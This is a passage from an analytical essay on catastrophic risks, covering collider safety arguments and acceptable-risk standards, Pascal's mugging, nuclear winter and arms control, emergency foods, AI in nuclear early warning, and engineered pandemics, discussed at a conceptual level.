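RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published this repair. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, take the episode as evidence that even careful safety arguments can contain serious gaps. A report that gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion is really giving the probability if its argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

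*P*(X) = *P*(X given A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X given not A) × *P*(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. A smaller figure in the report would therefore barely reduce the total. For example, if Strumia's exponent were 1,000, the chance of a collision starting vacuum decay would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁴, but nobody can be nearly that sure that the physics behind the calculation is right.

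A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. But when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, though it could be much higher. The correction hardly matters for large risks, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

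"Probing the Improbable" also separates three places where an argument can fail: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which had not yet been discovered, so he put the planet's age at only 20 to 40 million years. In 1954 American weapons designers understood nuclear physics well, but their model of the Castle Bravo bomb ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculations can go wrong even when lives depend on them, and hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One study of the strangelet risk at RHIC took about 30 steps to reach its answer. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk of two in a billion a year that the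 study allowed for.

The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and it depends on what counts as a flaw. Most errors are harmless. Reviewers found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals, but these were mostly rounding and copying slips. If every slip counts as a flaw, *P*(not A) should be high and *P*(X given not A) very low. Combining the error rate for slips with the danger from a fatal error would be a mistake.

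### What separate arguments add

A second safety argument greatly lowers the estimated risk if it can fail only for different reasons from the first. Suppose two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and with the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if both rest on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, adding more arguments that share it cannot bring the total below about one in ten million. Kent points out that the collider arguments overlap, because interpreting the cosmic-ray evidence relies on some of the same physics as the theoretical argument.

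The argument that black holes made by the LHC would be safe has this layered form. They should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth and the Sun would have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. If they are both stable and neutral, the survival of old white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that they are harmless. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled whether the LHC was safe. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, based on the 6.5 billion people then alive. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and asked for a further review that included experts from outside physics.

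CERN started the machine anyway. The 0.15% figure is less demanding than it sounds, because a failed safety argument does not itself make it possible to destroy the Earth. A strangelet disaster would still require every condition on Kent's list to hold. The one well-documented gap in the RHIC argument could also be repaired. These points suggest that the danger is very small, but they do not establish a probability, so the request for more work was reasonable.

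### Kent's expected-deaths test

In the debate over RHIC, three physicists calculated that the chance of a strangelet destroying the Earth during its ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and described this limit as safe. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain deaths of the expected number of people, so the upper limit on the risk was not reassuring. The true risk may well be zero, but Kent argues that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. The leader of the CERN panel called multiplying the probability by the number of deaths "absurd", but he needed some other way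 to take the size of the loss into account.

The four physicists who reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven had made a worse mistake. In the first version of their review, they said that one of their limits on the risk, about 1 in 10,000 based on the Moon's survival, left "a comfortable margin of error". Under the same assumptions, if the risk at RHIC were that high, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is hardly evidence against such a risk. They withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism.

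Kent discusses several standards for an acceptable risk. The last column of the table gives the expected deaths at each limit with today's population of 8.3 billion.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million | 25,000 |
| No greater than the risk of extinction from a 10 km asteroid | 10⁻⁹ a year | 8 a year |
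| Less than one expected death | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| Consistent with British rules on radioactive waste | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| The same, counting 10¹⁷ future lives | 10⁻²² a year | 0.00001 a year |

The radioactive waste rules allow at most a one in a million annual risk of an event that would typically kill about five people. Kent scales this limit up to the whole world. He rejects the asteroid standard because an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The fact that everyone eventually dies would not excuse an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year.

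Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 10⁻¹² a year comes to about 0.008 expected deaths a year. It meets the asteroid standard and stays below one expected death for any run shorter than about 120 years, but it is 1,000 times too high for the waste standard. The waste standard is almost impossible to meet because the safety argument itself could be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a billion. Kent replies that physicists could have lowered their limits considerably by doing more research before running the experiment, and that society may have to accept delays. He also concedes that physics research has a small chance of leading to discoveries that save many lives, which has to be weighed against the risk.

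### What governments would pay

Cost-benefit analysis measures a policy's costs and benefits in money. American agencies value each life a policy is expected to save at several million dollars, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States under $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

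A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five ninths of the world's people. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Under less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

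The calculation excludes foreigners and nearly all future people, so it does not depend on the disputed value of later generations. Its weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a modest assumption. If the package reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, it would fail the most cautious version of the test.

For colliders, the result of the same method depends heavily on how reliable the safety argument is. If the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹² a year and each life is valued at $7 million, the risk to everyone alive costs about $58,000 a year, which is trivial for a large laboratory. If the probability is one in a million, the figure in Ord and colleagues' worked example, the cost is $58 billion.

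Shulman and Thornley warn against including the value of all future generations in such calculations. If losing those generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, which might mean cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would not support this, and many people would conclude that the reasoning was flawed.

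### Pascal's mugging and the case for a cut-off

The general problem is called Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the original version is by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and in it a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger claims magic powers and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) replaces the magic with research on existential risk. Its mugger asks for a drink in a pub, relying on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects the whole future of humanity.

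A possible reply is that tiny chances often cancel out. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. But not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. This argument is convincing for pencils but less convincing for colliders, because physicists have described particular ways colliders could go wrong.

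Some philosophers would instead ignore any probability below a cut-off. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra years is less than 1 in 10²¹. To avoid this, someone must refuse a trade at some point or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better.

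A cut-off of one in a million would stop the series at trade 13,809. The ticket held before that trade would still count as enormously valuable and the ticket after it as worthless, although their probabilities are almost identical. The result of applying a cut-off also depends on how people divide up risks. If 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, every experiment falls below the cut-off, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

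Doing without a cut-off also creates problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who always accepts such trades must prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite benefit, however large and certain. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes requiring people to choose an option only if, for every level of value, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level as the alternative, and a higher chance for some level. Because people are already very uncertain how good the world will be, this rule supports most ordinary gambles with a higher expected value. It does not require people to chase sufficiently small probabilities, and it needs no fixed threshold.

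### Which risks the objection affects

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss a danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. About 1 in 10 million commercial flights has a serious accident, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Even that limit is far too high by Kent's test, since a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 expected deaths.

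Price accepts that his principle could be abused in the way the mugger abuses expected value, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The estimates support him, since even superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 260 from AI. Their figure for nuclear war is lower, and their figure for engineered pathogens is lower still, at 1 in 10,000. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is no lower than that. Spread over a century, 1 in 10,000 is about one in a million a year, and British regulators already protect small groups from radioactive waste at that level of risk, so such risks can be taken seriously without counting future generations.

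One person's effect on these dangers may still be tiny. The EA Forum page compares this to voting, where a single ballot almost never decides an election but many ballots together do. Balfour's mugger cannot make this argument, because nothing suggests that many people buying drinks would make humanity safer.

Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets, one in a million per century, is closer to the cut-off for risks small enough to ignore. It equals about 1 in 100 million per year, a level of risk many people ignore in their own lives, so a cut-off could easily exclude it. But the estimate is based on counted asteroids and measured orbits rather than a stranger's promise, and telescopes can reduce the risk at modest cost.

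Collider accidents are the one case where the objection clearly applies. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit comes to 1 in 10 billion over a century, and any risk beyond that comes mostly from the chance that physicists have misunderstood something. Nobody can measure that chance, and banning colliders because of it would mean banning much other research too. An independent safety review before each new machine is much easier to justify, because it costs little compared with the machine and can find a flaw before the machine is switched on.

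## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nine countries have roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons (Robock, Xia and Mian, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, 2026). A decision or a mistake would be enough to start a nuclear war, whereas a collider disaster would require unknown physics. The explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the famine that followed could kill billions more in countries that were not bombed. Researchers disagree about how severe the famine would be, mainly because nobody knows how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere.

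### From the first explosion to famine

A government might fire the first nuclear weapon because it was losing a conventional war or had mistaken a false alarm for an attack. The war could stop there, but both sides would have reasons to continue. A government that expects an attack on its missiles may fire them before they can be destroyed. Russia and the United States would have little time to make that decision, because a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between them.

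The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an evidence review for the US Congress, proposes four scenarios for future research, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would use all their weapons, but the review committee thinks they would be more likely to use about half.

The flash from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by damaging buildings. If enough burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises and pulls in wind from all sides. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the conditions that researchers derived from the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings alight at the same time. There must also be at least 40 kg of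 fuel per square metre and little wind. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

Smoke from a burning city contains black soot, which absorbs sunlight. Like volcanic sulphate, soot that rises above the weather can stay there for years. It climbs higher as the sun heats it and the air around it. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier, and crops fail. Scientists recognized this danger, which they called nuclear winter, only in the early 1980s.

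### How many people would starve

In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the famine that six amounts of soot would cause. They simulated the climate for each amount and used the results to model sea fishing and crops of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stored food would run out in the first year, and that people would eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. They calculated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year if everyone else received 1,911 kilocalories a day.

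| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Size of each (thousand tonnes of TNT) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

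The first five rows are for wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is for a war between the United States, its allies, Russia and China. The study used 2010 population figures, which total 6.7 billion for the countries it covered, so about 80% of people in those countries would starve in the worst case. Even the death toll in the second row exceeds the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

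In the smallest war, crop production would fall by about 7% over the first five years. In the largest, the air over farmland would cool by up to 15°C, and production would fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

The death tolls depend heavily on what people would do. With up to 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still produce enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally between countries. Xia and colleagues left out hardier crops and emergency foods, which would reduce deaths, as well as shortages of fertilizer, fuel and transport, which would increase them. Their totals show what could happen if countries closed their borders and farmers changed little, and governments might well do better or worse.

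### The dispute over soot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found much milder effects from the smallest of these wars. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the fires themselves, whereas earlier researchers had assumed how high the soot would rise. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years.

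They also simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at the height the earlier researchers had assumed, and their climate model produced cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree much more about the fires than about the climate.

Hess describes three criticisms of the Los Alamos simulation, all from a group led by Robock. Reisner and colleagues used buildings and vegetation from a suburb of Atlanta, which supplied about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, far below the 40 kg a firestorm needs. They assumed dry, stable air, which left out the smoke-lifting storm clouds that large fires can create. They also simulated only 40 minutes of burning, while the fires in Hiroshima lasted for hours.

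In their defence, Reisner and colleagues argued that cities in India and Pakistan are mostly concrete, and their model suggests that fires in collapsed buildings would soon run short of oxygen. They answered Robock's criticism about fuel with two more simulations, one at the firestorm threshold and one with 18 times as much fuel, but the groups still disagree. The criticism is strong, because a simulation of a suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm cannot show what a firestorm in a dense city would do. Even if Reisner and colleagues are right about 100 small weapons, their result is only weak evidence about the effects of 4,400 larger ones.

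Other climate models support the later steps of the chain, though they differ on how long the effects would last. Wagman and colleagues (2020) found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the soot would reduce sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 study of a small war in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by around 5°C and the United States by around 4°C. Those effects last about six years.

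The climate's response to soot can also be uneven. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues used a Canadian climate model to simulate the effects of between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot. With the smallest amount, the world cooled by about 0.4°C in the first two months. In the first summer it was briefly about 0.4°C warmer than normal, because the heated atmosphere radiated warmth downwards. A longer cooling followed. Doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling between the sixth and fifteenth years, because larger amounts rise higher and last longer. They started the simulations with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so their results cannot settle the argument about fires.

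Wildfires provide a partial test of the nuclear winter theory. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, as the theory predicts. But those fires contributed at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest case in the table.

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond to the damage. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the committee largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. Robock and colleagues present the same review as support for nuclear winter. Both descriptions are fair, because nearly everyone accepts that a large amount of soot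 high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, and the committee did not say how much soot a war would put there.

Ross also points out that the sceptics have mostly worked for nuclear weapons laboratories, while university scientists have mostly found severe effects. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their conclusions. Many of the university scientists, in turn, hope their findings will discourage governments from striking first. These motives are a good reason to test the fire models independently, but they don't show which side is right about how concrete burns. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* describes a United Nations panel of 21 scientists that is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

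### How likely a nuclear war is

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it ended in 1945, when only the United States had them and nobody could retaliate. The 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 are therefore a better guide to the risk than the full 82 years, in which one case suggests a risk of about 1.2% a year. If the annual risk since 1949 had been 3%, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would have been only about 10%. At 1% it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is good evidence against a risk far above 3%, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

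Researchers also study near misses. According to Common Dreams, the Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Accidents and close calls involve different dangers. When an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs, the worst likely outcome was an explosion on American soil. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A different decision could have contributed to a full-scale war.

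Near misses can suggest that the world has been lucky or that its safeguards work. The annual risk of war from false alarms and similar incidents is roughly

number of close calls a year × chance that a close call leads to war

A long list of close calls makes the first factor larger. But since none of them led to war, it also makes the second factor smaller. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the second factor at 1/(*k* + 2) after *k* close calls without a war. With 21 close calls in 63 years, the annual risk comes to

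21/63 × 1/23 ≈ 1.4%

If secret archives revealed that there had been 100 close calls, the same calculation would give 1.6%. Each additional near miss is another occasion when war could have started, but also another when something prevented it, so the two effects almost cancel out.

A near miss is more informative when historians can tell how many safeguards remained. If Petrov's superiors would have passed on any warning he gave them, and Soviet leaders would have believed it, his decision was nearly the last safeguard. If they would have waited for radar to confirm the attack, the danger was much smaller. Historians can agree on every fact about that night and still disagree about how many safeguards remained, because the answer depends on what people would have done in a situation they never faced.

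*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* cites two quantitative models that put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Mark Lynas uses the same figure, which compounds to 63% over a century, in a book summarized in Next Big Idea Club's *Six Minutes to End Civilization*. Expert elicitation can account for current politics, which historical averages miss, but century-long forecasts remain untested.

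### Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction

Estimating the risk of extinction takes two more steps. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, or 39% a century. If one such war in ten becomes a full exchange between the largest nuclear powers, and one full exchange in 1,000 causes extinction, the risk over the century is

0.39 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00004

This is about 1 in 25,000. If the two models that give full-scale war a 1% chance per year are right, the first two factors together are 63% instead of 4%, and the result rises to about 1 in 1,600.

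The chance that a full exchange would cause extinction is the least certain of the three factors. The historical record gives some evidence about the chance of war, and military plans give some about escalation. But there has never been a full exchange, and most models of its effects cover only the first 15 or 20 years. The figure of 1 in 1,000 could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

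Published estimates imply a higher figure. If the first two factors stay the same, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 implies that about one in 40 full nuclear exchanges would cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate implies that a similar share would cause extinction specifically.

Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he knew of no scientific pathway from existing arsenals to extinction, while the Lancet Commission says nuclear war has "extinction potential". Xia and colleagues' results favour Ord's view. In their worst case, more than a billion people would still have food after two years. Australia and New Zealand would suffer much smaller losses than most countries, partly because Australian wheat would grow about as well as before. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and colleagues, 2023) examines which crops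 New Zealand could grow through a nuclear winter if all its foreign trade stopped. Extinction would require every surviving group to die out, including those that could fish or grow hardy crops.

The famine estimates exclude radioactive fallout and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground after soot damaged the ozone layer. The University of Exeter reports that about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material attached to the soot would settle in the Southern Hemisphere, so distance would not protect people completely. But to cause extinction, either effect would have to be deadly everywhere, even to people who stayed mostly indoors.

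Ord's argument is weaker as evidence about dangers that nobody has discovered. In 1958 an adviser to President Eisenhower wrote that no one knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or to crops, and that it might extinguish life on the planet. Scientists took more than twenty years after that to recognize nuclear winter, now thought to be potentially the deadliest effect of nuclear war, and they could have missed other effects.

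The Commission's phrase means only that extinction is possible. The passages that Common Dreams quotes describe a famine that affects every region, not one that kills everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The known effects better support Ord's view, but a permanent collapse of civilization is harder to rule out, because no one has good evidence about what a billion hungry survivors could rebuild.

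### Arms control after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on American or Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. He later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer and argued that a new treaty should include China.

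China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. It is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, which helps explain why China has resisted a three-way treaty, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

The United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks on the day the treaty expired, and their diplomats met in Geneva on 23 February, as Fakti.bg (2026) reported, citing Reuters. In May, the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's (2026) *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The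 Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports plans for three-way talks. This is an improvement on February, although talks about reducing risk do not themselves limit weapons.

Expanding nuclear arsenals would probably increase the danger less than deep cuts would reduce it. The National Academies committee notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so adding warheads to an already enormous war would make less difference. For the same reason, small cuts would do little to prevent famine. Xia and colleagues estimate that even 250 weapons could starve 926 million people.

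Any new treaty would also need verification. Satellite images can show missile silos and bombers but not how many warheads a missile carries, so inspections mattered. Warheads in storage are harder still to count, and New START did not limit them. Physicists have proposed instruments that would compare the radiation from a warhead with that from one known to be genuine, without revealing the design. These could help governments agree to count every warhead, though inspectors would still have to find any that a country had hidden.

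### Foods that need little sunlight

Emergency foods could save lives after any catastrophe that dims the sun, including a supereruption or a large asteroid impact. Farmers could plant cold-tolerant crops closer to the equator and build simple greenhouses, and coastal countries could grow seaweed, which tolerates cool, dim conditions. Factories could turn wood and straw into sugar, or grow edible bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, found that people could combine such foods into adequate diets even in the 150-million-tonne case. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled a world that kept trading and adapted quickly, and concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths were preventable.

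These conclusions depend more on models than on trials. Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a severe nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit, have begun growing crops in chambers that imitate it. Field trials would be the next step. Work on some of the foods is at a much earlier stage. For example, researchers are still screening a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins.

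Storing ordinary food would be more reliable but expensive. Providing 8.3 billion people with 1,911 kilocalories a day for a year would take about 1.7 billion tonnes of grain, more than half of the world's annual cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain alone would cost about $430 billion, and a severe nuclear winter would last several years. Designing factories, testing crops and keeping seed in reserve would cost far less, although no one knows what the emergency foods themselves would cost at full scale.

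Sceptics doubt that people could make the change quickly enough. Xia and colleagues thought it would be difficult to do so in time for the second year, when stored food would already be gone. Governments might also refuse to export food, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. A war would destroy many of the factories and power stations needed to make fertilizer and emergency foods. These objections apply much less to a supereruption, which would leave most of the world's industry intact, or to an asteroid discovered decades in advance. Seaweed and hardy crops are therefore the safer preparation for a nuclear war, while factory foods look more promising for natural disasters.

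Preparing emergency foods could in theory make nuclear war more likely, but this is a poor reason not to prepare. Some scientists argue that a country would hesitate to attack first if the smoke from its enemy's cities would ruin its own harvests. A government that expected to feed its people might lose that reason for restraint. But retaliation is a much stronger deterrent, and emergency foods would not protect the country's cities from it.

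### Early warning and AI in nuclear command

Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. If false alarms happen once every three years and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, only about one alarm in 330 will be real. Adding a second sensor that works differently and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms would reduce confirmed false alarms to about one every 300 years, but more than three quarters of all confirmed alarms would still be false. Better sensors can greatly reduce the number of dangerous false alarms, but leaders would still need time to question a confirmed one.

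The Lamp quotes a joint editorial by medical journals that warns that hypersonic missiles shorten the time people have to distinguish an attack from a false alarm. This makes it more tempting to rely on AI, which can combine satellite and radar data faster than any officer. AI could also make warnings more accurate, for example by recognizing sunlight reflected from clouds, which caused the false alarm in 1983.

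AI could also remove the independence that makes a second sensor valuable. If one AI system interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single error could make both appear to show an attack. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system on, so they would have to rely on simulations. Officers might trust the system too much. Petrov doubted his computer's warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve far more. A warning that came with a fluent explanation would be harder to reject.

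The Lancet Commission lists the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a war could begin, and the Global Challenges Foundation now treats AI in military decision-making as a separate global catastrophic risk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also does not cover the more likely danger that a person will make the final decision within a few minutes, based on wrong advice from an AI system.

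AI could threaten nuclear stability even if it has no role in launch decisions. Nuclear powers rely on submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate, so an AI system that could find submarines might make a government fear losing its weapons and use them early. Using AI to look for faults in warning systems is much less risky, because a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than a launch.

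## Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

A pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) multiplies in the people it infects and travels with them, so even a small release could start a worldwide disaster. *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) attributes the vast majority of the risk of a biological catastrophe to human action rather than nature. Published estimates of the existential part of that risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and researchers disagree about how much AI adds to it.

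### Why a designed disease could be worse than a natural one

Natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an estimate that plague killed 25 million people in the sixth century, over 10% of the world's population at the time. If those deaths came within a few years, the plague was a global catastrophe by today's usual definition.

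Natural selection often works against diseases that are both very deadly and very contagious, because a pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill, but it hardly ever passes between people. Chickenpox infects over 95% of people in some populations and rarely kills. No known disease is as deadly as rabies and as contagious as chickenpox. Someone designing a pathogen could aim for that combination, and could also try to defeat existing vaccines and drugs. Nobody knows how close a designer could get, since biologists still find it hard to predict how changing one trait will affect the others.

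Governments have had the most resources for developing biological weapons. Histories of biological warfare describe seven state programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. There is no evidence that any of them tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, which would also have killed the attacker's own people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that a government might still want such a weapon as a deterrent, as governments do nuclear weapons.

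A few groups have wanted human extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for that purpose but lacked the necessary skill. Ord argues that very few people would want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that as biotechnology gets easier, the growing group of people who could do it is more likely to include someone who would. If one capable person in 10 million would try, the chance that at least one would is 0.1% with 10,000 capable people in the world and almost 10% with a million.

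### Accidents in laboratories

A pandemic could also start by accident. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the building. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people. Ord thinks the record of such escapes is much worse than most people realize. In early 2024 he said credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

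He is especially concerned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly to learn which natural strains could become dangerous. Defenders hope the work will lead to earlier warnings and better vaccines. But deciding not to create a pathogen removes the risk of a laboratory accident with it, whereas better locks and training only reduce that risk.

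### Why some people would probably survive

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote communities, kill people with rare genetic resistance and get past every treatment and quarantine. Even a pathogen that killed 95% of the world's people would leave 415 million alive.

Diseases have occasionally come close to destroying whole populations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the example of the Western Abenaki of North America, 98% of whom died after European diseases arrived. Disease also appears to have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. But these were small populations, each in one region, with no previous exposure and no modern medicine. Even a 98% loss worldwide would leave 166 million people alive.

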